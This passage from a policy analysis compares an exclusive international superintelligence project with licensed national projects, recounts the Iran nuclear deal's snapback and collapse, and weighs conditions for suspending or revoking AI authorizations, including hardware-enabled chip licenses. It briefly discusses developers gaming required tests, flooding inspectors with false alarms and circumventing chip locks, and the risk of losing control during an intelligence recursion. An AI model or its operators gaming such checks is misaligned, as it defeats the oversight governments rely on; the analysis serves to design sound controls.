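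Licenses that limit only computing power would therefore not preserve the balance. The terms would also have to cover methods, as the approved list in the Scher draft does, or require the leader to wait or share its findings. They would have to either ban an intelligence recursion or limit it to a pace that both sides could match. The further ahead the leader is, the more it would give up under any of these terms.

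### How the two models compare

Under an exclusive mandate, a rival mainly fears that somebody will capture the one project, because nobody else would have a comparable system to stop them. Under licensing, it mainly fears falling behind, but it also has to worry about accidents at more projects. If each project independently has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is about 4 percent with two projects and nearly 10 percent with five. Common safety rules might lower these figures, but a single project might also be safer because, with no competitors, it could take more time.

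An exclusive mandate is easier to verify from outside than several licensed projects, because any large training run elsewhere is a violation whatever its purpose. Exclusive ownership was attractive in the atomic plans of 1946 for the same reason. With licensed projects, inspectors have to look inside each run and decide whether it complies with the license. Under both models, inspectors must also search for secret datacenters.

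Trager and colleagues propose that the leading AI states inspect their own companies, but each state would then have to rely on its rival's regulators. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that an elevator inspection by the owner of the house might be less credible than an outsider's. Their proposal would also let states ask the international organization to monitor companies directly. Between rivals, direct monitoring would probably have to be compulsory, which would bring back the risk of leaks that home supervision was meant to avoid.

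A single theft would do more damage under an exclusive mandate, because the thief would gain the most capable system in the world and no other project would have a comparable one. Under licensing, theft is more likely but gives a rival state less of an advantage. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 percent with two sites and 23 percent with five. Licensing is worse against terrorists, because it gives them more sites to steal from and they could do great harm without the best model.

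Seizure by the host is mainly a danger for the exclusive project. A government that holds a license already controls its own datacenters, so it has nothing to seize, though it can still break the terms of the license. A neutral host for the exclusive project, such as Singapore, would be less likely than a great power to use the system for conquest, but less able to keep a great power out.

The strongest argument for exclusivity is that it reduces the pressure to race. MAGIC's rule that work must stop until its designs are safe is much easier to follow if no competitor is about to overtake the project. Licensed projects can slow down together, but only if each believes the others are slowing down too. Belfield ranks a national project below a private or an allied one for avoiding adversarial races and conflict, but above both for security. That ranking compares Western options that no rival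 has licensed, so it is better evidence against unlicensed national projects than against licensed ones.

An exclusive mandate would not end the race if states suspected each other of hiding projects. It might even start a race before the mandate was awarded, as each leading state hurried to make its own laboratory the obvious choice.

Licensing looks easier to agree on because existing projects could continue. Under an exclusive mandate, American and Chinese companies would have to stop their most advanced work or hand it over. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that the United States and a few other countries would begin with domestic moratoriums and build a treaty on them. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

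Even so, agreement on licenses could be hard to reach. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers have long shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge. The trade penalties would also work better on a medium-sized economy than on China or the United States. And Washington would readily sign a license only if it let American companies keep extending their lead, but in the two-power example that kind of license brings threats back.

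### Whether a monopoly concentrates too much power

Any exclusive project can be accused of creating the danger it is supposed to prevent. If only one institution has superintelligence, whoever controls that institution may be able to control everyone else, and the members that wrote its rules may no longer be able to enforce them.

Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to abuse the system than a single country, because its members would check each other. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would otherwise expect one government to develop superintelligence alone, but it is less persuasive to China, which would be asked to rely on its adversaries' good character.

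Scher and colleagues face a related objection, that their controls on chips and research could serve an authoritarian government. They answer that the present course is worse because it would probably leave control over superintelligence with between one and ten people in a private company. This argument supports their plan better than it supports a monopoly like MAGIC. Under their draft, nobody builds superintelligence until governments have had time to prepare for it, whereas an exclusive project would build it if its safety work succeeded.

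Licensing does not avoid concentrated power either. Two national projects may restrain each other abroad while each strengthens its own government at home, and Belfield warns that a national project could be used to undermine democracy. A rival government may not object to this, since a ruling party that fears foreign domination could find a licensed domestic monopoly very attractive. The people living under that monopoly would have no part in the negotiations.

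The two models can also be combined. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) suggests two thresholds. Above the higher one, only MAGIC could develop AI. Between the two, other developers could work under MAGIC or a regulator it had certified, but would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. Below the lower one, MAGIC would not interfere. National projects could then keep competing at levels where no one yet fears a rival's lead, and governments would have to share control only of the most dangerous work. They would still have to agree on where that work begins, and each would have reason to set that threshold just above what its own laboratories were about to do.

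## The Iran nuclear deal: approval, withdrawal, snapback and attack

Licenses for national AI projects would closely resemble the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran's agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union let it keep enriching uranium within limits and under inspection. Several of those governments suspected that Iran wanted the uranium for a bomb, as did Israel, which was not a party. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal six days after the parties reached it. Within ten years the United States had left the deal, Iran had broken its limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

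### What the deal allowed

In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. The JCPOA replaced that order with permission to enrich on stated terms. Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell* and an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, give the main limits.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
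| Centrifuges at the Natanz plant | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment, though 1,044 centrifuges could stay | 15 years |

Iran had to shrink its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. It gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and destroyed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for bombs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA confirmed on January 16, 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and the UN sanctions resolutions lapsed.

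The separative work formula gives an estimate of how long Iran would have needed, under the limits, to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. If Iran had used up its permitted stockpile and then switched to natural uranium, one bomb's worth would have taken about 4,400 SWU, or just under a year, which is close to the one-year warning the Obama administration had aimed for.

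That warning time would have shrunk even if everyone had kept to the deal. From the eighth year, Iran could start building advanced centrifuges, which the Bipartisan Policy Center expected to give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first period ended. Iran had bargained for this, and the text in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* promises a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" to the next stage of peaceful enrichment. A government that feared an Iranian bomb could therefore estimate when it would stop finding the deal reassuring.

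### What resolution 2231 made binding

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231 on July 20, 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The verbs in the Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) vary greatly in strength.

In the resolution, the Council only "endorses" the deal and "urges" its full implementation. It also "calls upon" all states to support the deal and refrain from actions that undermine it. This request was the closest the resolution came to protecting Iran's program, but it was not binding. The resolution added no duty beyond the Charter's general ban on force, so covert sabotage was no more clearly illegal than before.

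The Council also did not order Iran to observe the nuclear limits. The deal describes the commitments of the E3/EU+3 and Iran as "voluntary measures", including Iran's limits on enrichment and the American promise to lift sanctions. Iran later accused the United States of violating the resolution by leaving the deal, but it could not point to a paragraph in which the Council "decides" that the United States must stay.

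The binding parts mostly concern sanctions. The Council decided to end its earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, and to keep some restrictions on arms, missile technology and nuclear supplies for fixed periods. It also decided that the resolution would expire on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. The Council used the weaker phrase "called upon" when it asked Iran not to work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Iran went on testing missiles.

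Unlike an AI project with a mandate, Iran gained a legal permission it had lacked, because the Council had earlier prohibited it from enriching uranium. The Council also said that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for any other state.

### How snapback worked

Western governments worried that Iran might cheat after sanctions were lifted and that Russia or China would then veto new ones. They wrote the snapback clause so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions.

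1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Council members have ten days to propose a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If none of them does, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within thirty days of the notice.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

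The Council would vote on whether to *continue* the relief, and a veto would defeat that proposal. France, Britain or the United States could therefore give notice and then use its veto to bring the sanctions back, whatever the other fourteen members wanted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this. If the complaining state told the Council within the thirty days that the problem was solved, the relief would continue.

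The Council never had to decide whether a complaint was true, because the complaining state's belief was enough to start the snapback process. The clause was also one-sided, because the only penalty it could bring was sanctions on Iran, even if Iran gave notice that the United States had broken its promises.

Snapback was also an all-or-nothing penalty. The resolution notes Iran's statement that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop keeping the deal. A government that used snapback over a modest breach could therefore expect to lose the deal's limits and extra inspections, which gave it a reason to wait.

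### Withdrawal, breach and sabotage

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on May 8, 2018, without a vote in Congress. The IAEA sent the Security Council verification reports that February and May (United Nations, 2018). Its inspectors had found Iran within the deal's limits. Trump objected to the deal's expiry dates and to what it left out, including missiles and Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

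The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November 2018. It threatened to penalize foreign companies as well as American ones, so many European firms left Iran even though their governments still supported the deal. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any operational limits, though inspectors kept their wider access until February 2021.

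Sabotage followed while the other participants were still trying to save the deal. On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In November, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons program, was shot dead. On April 11, 2021, another explosion cut power to the underground plant at Natanz, days after talks on an American return to the deal had begun in Vienna. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim responsibility.

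The attacks damaged equipment but also hardened Iran's policy. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent and cuts to inspections. Within a week of the April blackout, Iran was enriching to 60 percent for the first time.

The United States meanwhile tried to use the deal's snapback clause, even though it had left the deal. On August 20, 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice that Iran was in breach. Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant, and Pompeo argued that this gave it the right to use the clause. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that the United States had lost that right when it publicly ended its participation. The Council's presidents refused to put the required resolution to a vote. On September 19 the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but almost no other country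 enforced them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

### Attack and the return of sanctions

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April, and another round was scheduled for June 15. American aircraft joined the bombing on June 22, and a ceasefire took effect on June 24.

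The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). But Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Enriching a tenth of that stock to bomb grade takes less than 80 separative work units (SWU). The plant the deal allowed could have done that in about six days, whereas producing enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon under the deal's limits would have taken almost a year.

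The bombing also disrupted inspections. Iran had told the IAEA on June 12 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have never seen the plant. Later that month, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

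Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the snapback clause on August 28, 2025. They had little time left, because the notice period would have run past the resolution's expiry on October 18 if they had waited until after about September 17. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but no agreement followed.

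On September 19 the Council rejected the resolution to continue the relief, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. It would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed on September 26, according to UN News' *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025). The thirty days ended at midnight on September 27, and the snapback was complete on September 28, according to Britain's delegate in a United Nations transcript.

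Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran have returned. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that they dispute the three European governments' right to give notice, and hold that resolution 2231 expired in full on October 18, ending all UN sanctions under it. In 2020 the United States was nearly alone in claiming that sanctions were back, but this time most of the Council agreed that they were.

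China and Russia could not veto snapback, but they have obstructed it in other ways. The sanctions committee works by consensus, so they have blocked its reports, list updates and panel of experts. When the committee received nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, China and Russia replied each time that they did not recognize the committee, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). In March 2026 they also tried to keep the subject off the agenda, but vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, and they lost by eleven to two, with two abstentions. In a VOA editorial, the US government accuses Russia of violating the restored resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

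### War and deadlock in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and American and Iranian negotiators were again in talks at the time. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the war hit nuclear facilities again.

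In response, the Council did little to defend a program it had once endorsed. On March 11 it condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four votes.

On June 17, after a ceasefire in April, Presidents Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that declared the war over. It opened 60 days of nuclear negotiations and waived some sanctions in the meantime (Axios, *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Each side also promised to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the other (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). On paper, this went further than anything in resolution 2231, because the United States promised not even to threaten force. But Trump warned the same day that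 military action could resume if Iran did not comply (Vilches Arguello, *US Releases Full Iran Memorandum as Trump Warns Deal Remains Conditional*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iranian attacks on merchant ships.

On September 9, while the two sides were still exchanging strikes, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and joined Iran in a statement that the decision lacked a legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met the next day without result. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the Council's sanctions committee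 still had no chair.

By November neither inspection nor diplomacy had recovered. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. The agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter and did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was. On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). A week earlier he had defended the bombing and said he would do it again.

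### Whether threats fell while the deal held

Both sides fully complied with the deal for less than 28 months, from January 2016 to May 2018. No publicly known attack damaged an Iranian nuclear site in that time. In the years before the deal, the Stuxnet malware had wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, assassins had killed several nuclear scientists, and Israel had openly prepared for air strikes.

The deal may not explain the whole difference, because the known killings had stopped by 2012, more than three years before it took effect, and a successful covert operation may leave no public trace. The United States also kept its threat but made it conditional on Iran's conduct. President Obama said that military options would remain available if Iran went for a bomb.

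Israel never treated the program as exempt. On the day negotiators concluded the deal, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it a historic mistake and said Israel was not bound by it. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole Iran's nuclear archive. Spying is compatible with an exemption, but Netanyahu used the files to argue against the deal.

Israel held back from attacking, and had two reasons to. The deal's limits kept Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, which made an attack less urgent. An attack would also have wrecked an agreement that Israel's main ally had negotiated. The American withdrawal removed the second reason at once, and Iran's breaches then gradually weakened the first. The Natanz explosion of July 2020 came about two years after the withdrawal and one year after Iran exceeded the limits, so the timing does not show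 which change mattered more.

### Failed approval or abandoned approval

One reading is that multilateral approval failed. The deal had the support of all five permanent Security Council members, a unanimous resolution and some of the most intrusive inspections any state had accepted, yet one change of government in Washington was enough to undo it. Israel took no part in the talks and had no reason to feel bound by the result. Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Western governments say has no civilian justification. On this view the approval achieved only a delay, which would have ended soon anyway because the deal's terms had expiry dates.

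Defenders of the deal reply that nobody bombed the program while the deal was working. Iran gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium, and inspectors said it was keeping its promises when the United States left. The open attacks came seven years later, after the limits had gone. Iran goes further and says that its "non-compliance" results from the attacks. The attacks may explain why it bars inspectors now, but they can't explain the board's finding of June 12, 2025, which came a day before the first bombs fell.

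The dates seem to support the defenders' case, with the important qualification that Resolution 2231 was still in force when Iran was attacked in June 2025. The Council's endorsement alone was not enough to deter the attackers. Whatever protection Iran had before then probably came from the limits on its program and from Washington's stake in the deal, and both were gone by the time of the attack.

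Neither side can prove what would have happened if the United States had stayed in the deal. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz would have ended around the start of 2026, and the time Iran needed to build a bomb would have begun to shrink under terms that all the parties had accepted. Israel might have attacked then, or the parties might have negotiated an extension, as some of the deal's supporters had hoped.

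Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that any new agreement should also go to the Security Council, to reinforce its terms. Iran has now been attacked twice during negotiations, so it would have reason to ask for more than an endorsement this time. Lifting the restored sanctions would also be awkward, because Russia and China would have to vote for, or at least not veto, the removal of measures that both governments say no longer exist.

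## Conditions, suspension and revocation

A rival that approves a frontier project will want to be able to withdraw its approval if the engineers break the terms or the system proves more dangerous than expected. That power would also give the rival influence after the vote, because the project's owner would have to keep the rival reasonably content.

The project's owner wants the approval to last because it has accepted inspectors and shared its profits in return for its rivals' restraint. That restraint is worth very little if any one government can end the approval at will. An owner that expects to lose its approval also has a reason to finish the system before that happens, so making revocation too easy could speed up the work that its rivals fear.

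### Five kinds of condition

An approval with an expiry date ends on that date unless the members renew it. Staged approval covers one step of the work at a time. Suspension stops the work after a suspected breach but leaves the approval in place while someone investigates. Automatic revocation ends the approval without a vote when a specified event occurs, such as an undeclared training run. Revocation by vote ends it when enough members agree.

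| Condition | Who triggers it | Who judges the facts | Who loses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Nobody; the date arrives | The members, if they vote on renewal | The owner, whose approval ends |
| Staged approval | The owner, by applying for the next stage | The members, on the owner's and inspectors' evidence | The owner, who cannot move on |
| Suspension | An inspector or official | The same official at first, the members later | The rival before the work stops, the owner afterwards |
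| Automatic revocation | Whoever records the event | Whoever runs the measurements | The rival, if nobody records the event |
| Revocation by vote | A member that proposes it | The members | The rival, because the work continues |

Revocation by vote suits the owner best, especially if the owner has a veto.

An expiry date is hard to dispute because it requires no finding of fact, but it applies regardless of how the project has behaved. Careful and careless projects alike keep their approval until that date and then lose it.

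Staged approval requires the owner to produce evidence before each step, but the most important step, an intelligence recursion, may have no clear beginning. Engineers might let AI systems write the code, then choose the experiments, then judge the results, and so start the recursion without ever applying for approval.

Scher and colleagues include a strict form of suspension in their draft agreement between the United States and China. If the technical body finds that it cannot verify well enough what a group of chips is doing, the host must power them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The host loses the use of the chips if it can't make its own conduct visible, even if nobody has proved a violation. However, either country's veto over the technical body might keep this rule from working.

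Automatic revocation is only as reliable as the measurements that trigger it. Even the snapback clause against Iran was only partly automatic, because a government had to complain before the thirty-day countdown to renewed sanctions began.

### Tests for a good condition

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks when states that have agreed to hold AI back should relax the limit. Approving a frontier project under such an agreement would relax the limit, so the tests for doing so also apply to granting permission and, with some adjustment, to withdrawing it. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. It also assumes that they cannot physically stop each other's work, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

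Finke surveyed arms control treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, along with the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None of them defines a success that would end the treaty. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave while the problem remains.

A rival that wants a way out of the agreement has to write one into the terms, because it can't rely on general treaty law to provide one. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other things, the parties did not foresee the change. A government that joined because it feared rapid AI progress could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen that progress.

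Finke proposes four tests for a condition and ranks them in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: it tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Sovereignty: it leaves a state some way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence they all trust.
4. Precedent: something like it has worked in an earlier agreement.

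| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
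| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but experts would have to agree on how much progress is enough, and governments might not accept their judgment.

The global project gets a medium grade for accuracy because it would reduce the danger only indirectly. Companies that no longer had to race each other could spend more on safety, but the project would still need its own rules on when to slow down or stop. The project scores poorly on sovereignty and precedent because it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any one member. Any state whose participation the terms required could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying out.

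The high grade for verifiability is less reassuring than it looks because, although anyone can see whether a global project exists, a rival deciding whether to revoke its approval needs to know what the project is doing. Creating a joint project might be a reasonable condition for letting work begin, but it doesn't help a rival decide when the work should end.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not accept those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research and left the binding limits to a protocol two years later. Finke would set the limits at the start, because AI moves much faster, and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

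If the members cannot agree on renewal, the expiry of a ban frees the owner to build, while the expiry of a permission stops the owner. A rival that borrowed Finke's timetable would have to be careful about whether it was setting an expiry date for a ban or a permission.

### What remains after revocation

If a government revokes the license of an enrichment plant, inspectors can watch workers take the centrifuges apart and count the pieces. They have no equivalent way to check that a trained model is gone, so an owner that deleted every copy could not prove it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that ordinary training saves many copies of the weights across many chips, and that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

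Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. Once the model exists, monitors who used to watch a few large sites have to worry about very small ones too. The engineers also remember how they built it.

Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose control over AI by whether they could regain it. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but Barnett considers the loss almost impossible to reverse once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model or found a much more efficient training method. Revoking a project's authorization is therefore far more useful before a dangerous training run than after it.

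The commitment problem also returns, because the owner needs permission less as the system improves. A superintelligence could replace foreign engineers, earn enough for the owner to withstand trade penalties, and perhaps defend the datacenters. The threat of revocation would therefore be strongest while the system was still fairly harmless. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) predicts that states that are falling behind will anticipate this. Such states may prefer to press for guarantees early, while their military and economic power still gives them leverage.

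### How long a clause takes when research speeds up

The deadlines in an agreement are set in calendar days, but the danger depends on how much research can be done in that time. If research ran ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues consider for an intelligence recursion, some of the clauses discussed so far would allow the following amounts of progress.

| Clause | Calendar time | Equivalent at today's pace |
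|---|---|---|
| Access to a suspected site (Scher and colleagues) | 24 hours | 10 days |
| Explanation of a suspected breach (Scher and colleagues) | 5 days | 50 days |
| Snapback in the Iran deal | 30 days | About 10 months |
| Inspectors' reports in the model Security Council resolution | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Notice of withdrawal (Finke) | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| Expiry of the model resolution | 2 years | 20 years |

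Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier datacenter so far took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. The figure makes sense if construction time is the main limit on the outsider's progress, but much less sense if the outsider already has its chips and AI systems are doing the research.

To see what a useful trigger would need, let *k* be the speed of research compared with today. Let *D* be the number of days between the first sign of trouble that anyone could detect and the moment the work stops, and let *M* be the progress, in days at today's pace, that separates that first sign from the point where stopping no longer helps. The trigger works only if

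kD ≤ M

Suppose M is 180 days. At today's pace of research, the members have six months to notice the problem, argue about it and act. At ten times that pace they have 18 days, so a thirty-day clause fails even if somebody complains immediately. The clause would work only if research ran no more than six times as fast as it does now.

The pace of progress may also rise while the members deliberate. If it started at ten times today's pace and doubled every ten days, the thirty days would contain about 2.8 years of progress at today's pace, compared with ten months if it stayed constant.

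Members could gain time by setting the trigger earlier, at a milder capability. But Barnett warns that there are no clear points of no return, so members would be guessing at M. They could also shorten their procedures, though there is a limit to how fast governments can consult each other. Scher and colleagues already allow only five days for an explanation and one more for access, and two months of progress would take place in those six days.

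Stopping the work before the debate is more promising. If monitors notice a problem within two days and the chips are off a day later, the project has gained 30 days of progress, well within the 180-day margin. The members can then argue for a month or a year without the project gaining anything further.

A useful trigger for suspension would be something monitors can detect within hours, such as an undeclared training run, a gap in the records or a refusal to let them into a site. Work would then stop without a vote and restart only with the members' consent. Someone would also need a physical means of stopping the machines, because the project's managers could ignore a notice of suspension.

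### Stopping the machines

Barnett describes a last resort that needs no new technology, in which states power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. The owner would lose the income from its existing AI services as well as the dangerous research, so it would resist keeping the chips idle for long. More selective methods are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates how close each is to use.

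| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check the site | Usable now | The host can expel them |
| A cloud company cuts off the project | Usable now | It does not reach computers the project owns |
| Chips stop unless someone renews their license | Needs research and development | Tampering and forged licenses |
| Several governments must sign each license | Speculative | One of them may not answer |

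Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into the chips, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. So an authorization signed today could not depend on these controls for its first five years or more.

If expiring licenses worked, an owner would lose authorization unless the government renewed it, so nobody would have to send an order that the owner could defy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a government can in effect revoke such a license by not issuing the next one.

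*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests giving each chip a budget of operations, after which it needs outside approval to continue. This deals with part of the timing problem. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would perform about 10^26 operations under a thirty-day license. If the cluster had a total budget of 10^25 operations, its operator would need new approval after less than three days. With the same total budget, the operator of a cluster ten times as large would need it after about seven hours. More hardware therefore brings the next check sooner, but better methods do not, even though they achieve more with each operation.

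A license that needs several signatures needs a rule for what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, which Ansari lists as unresolved. If a missing signature stops the chips, a coup or a broken computer in one capital could shut down the project. If the project may continue after a deadline passes without an answer, someone who wants it to continue could attack the signing office to keep it from refusing.

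Aarne and Petrie would use licenses to let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect the blocs to use this ability mainly as leverage in negotiations, and compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM. The arrangement resembles the shared switches in a consortium, but would also cover separate national projects. The licenses would not stop someone from running a copied model on chips that don't require a license.

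### False alarms and bad faith

A mechanism that suspends authorization quickly will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. Suppose a monitoring system reviews a project every week and has a 1 percent chance each week of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Over a two-year mandate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65 percent. If a real breach happens about once in ten years and the system detects 90 percent of breaches, only about one alarm in seven is real.

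Revoking the approval at every alarm would thus usually punish an innocent owner. If each alarm instead paused the work for three days, the same owner would lose less than four days over the two years, on average. This is a strong reason to make the automatic response short and reversible, and to leave final revocation to people who have looked at the evidence.

Governments might also trigger a suspension on purpose. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, chips are turned off when inspectors can't verify what they are doing. A rival could therefore use the agreement to stop the project by secretly damaging the monitoring equipment, without attacking the project itself. Investigators would need to find out why the monitoring failed, and the terms would have to let the project restart once the equipment is replaced.

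Conditions based on incidents are especially easy to abuse. Finke warns that anyone who wants to keep limits on AI in place could deliberately cause incidents. A tracker cited in the paper counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a government looking for a pretext would usually find one soon. Finke's medium grade for the accuracy of this type of condition seems generous, since a period with few incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen if the limits were lifted.

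A cap on complaints would help. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, and both the accuser and the accused must have approved the inspectors. An authorization could limit stoppages in a similar way. If each of five rivals could halt the work three times a year for three days, the owner would lose at most 45 days, or 12 percent of the year, which is a large loss but one the owner could plan for.

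The owner can act in bad faith too. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a condition, whether or not that serves its purpose. They might train a system to do well on the required tests, or let harmless faults set off so many alarms that inspectors stop taking the alarms seriously.

Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips. If every rule change needs that state's signature, it can block the repair and remain the only one free of the limits. To guard against this, updates to the rules could lapse after a fixed period, perhaps three months. Aarne and Petrie also worry that governments could misuse the locks against others, and suggest that chips could always permit some basic work, such as running models the members have already found safe. A hospital would then keep its AI system even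 if its government lost a dispute over a training run.

### Whether revocation brings back the threat

Withdrawing approval from a project does not authorize anyone to attack it, because the UN Charter's ban on force applies to unapproved projects as well. Withdrawal ends any additional duty not to interfere, so the law on covert sabotage becomes as unsettled as it was before the approval. If the authorization rests on a treaty, a rival may be able to suspend that duty without a formal revocation. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a state specially affected by a material breach to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and this could include its promise to leave the project alone.

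In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of its ceasefire terms had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorization of force. Many other governments rejected the argument, but the invasion went ahead. To prevent a similar claim about an AI project, the drafters of its authorization would have to state that neither a breach nor a revocation permits the use of force.

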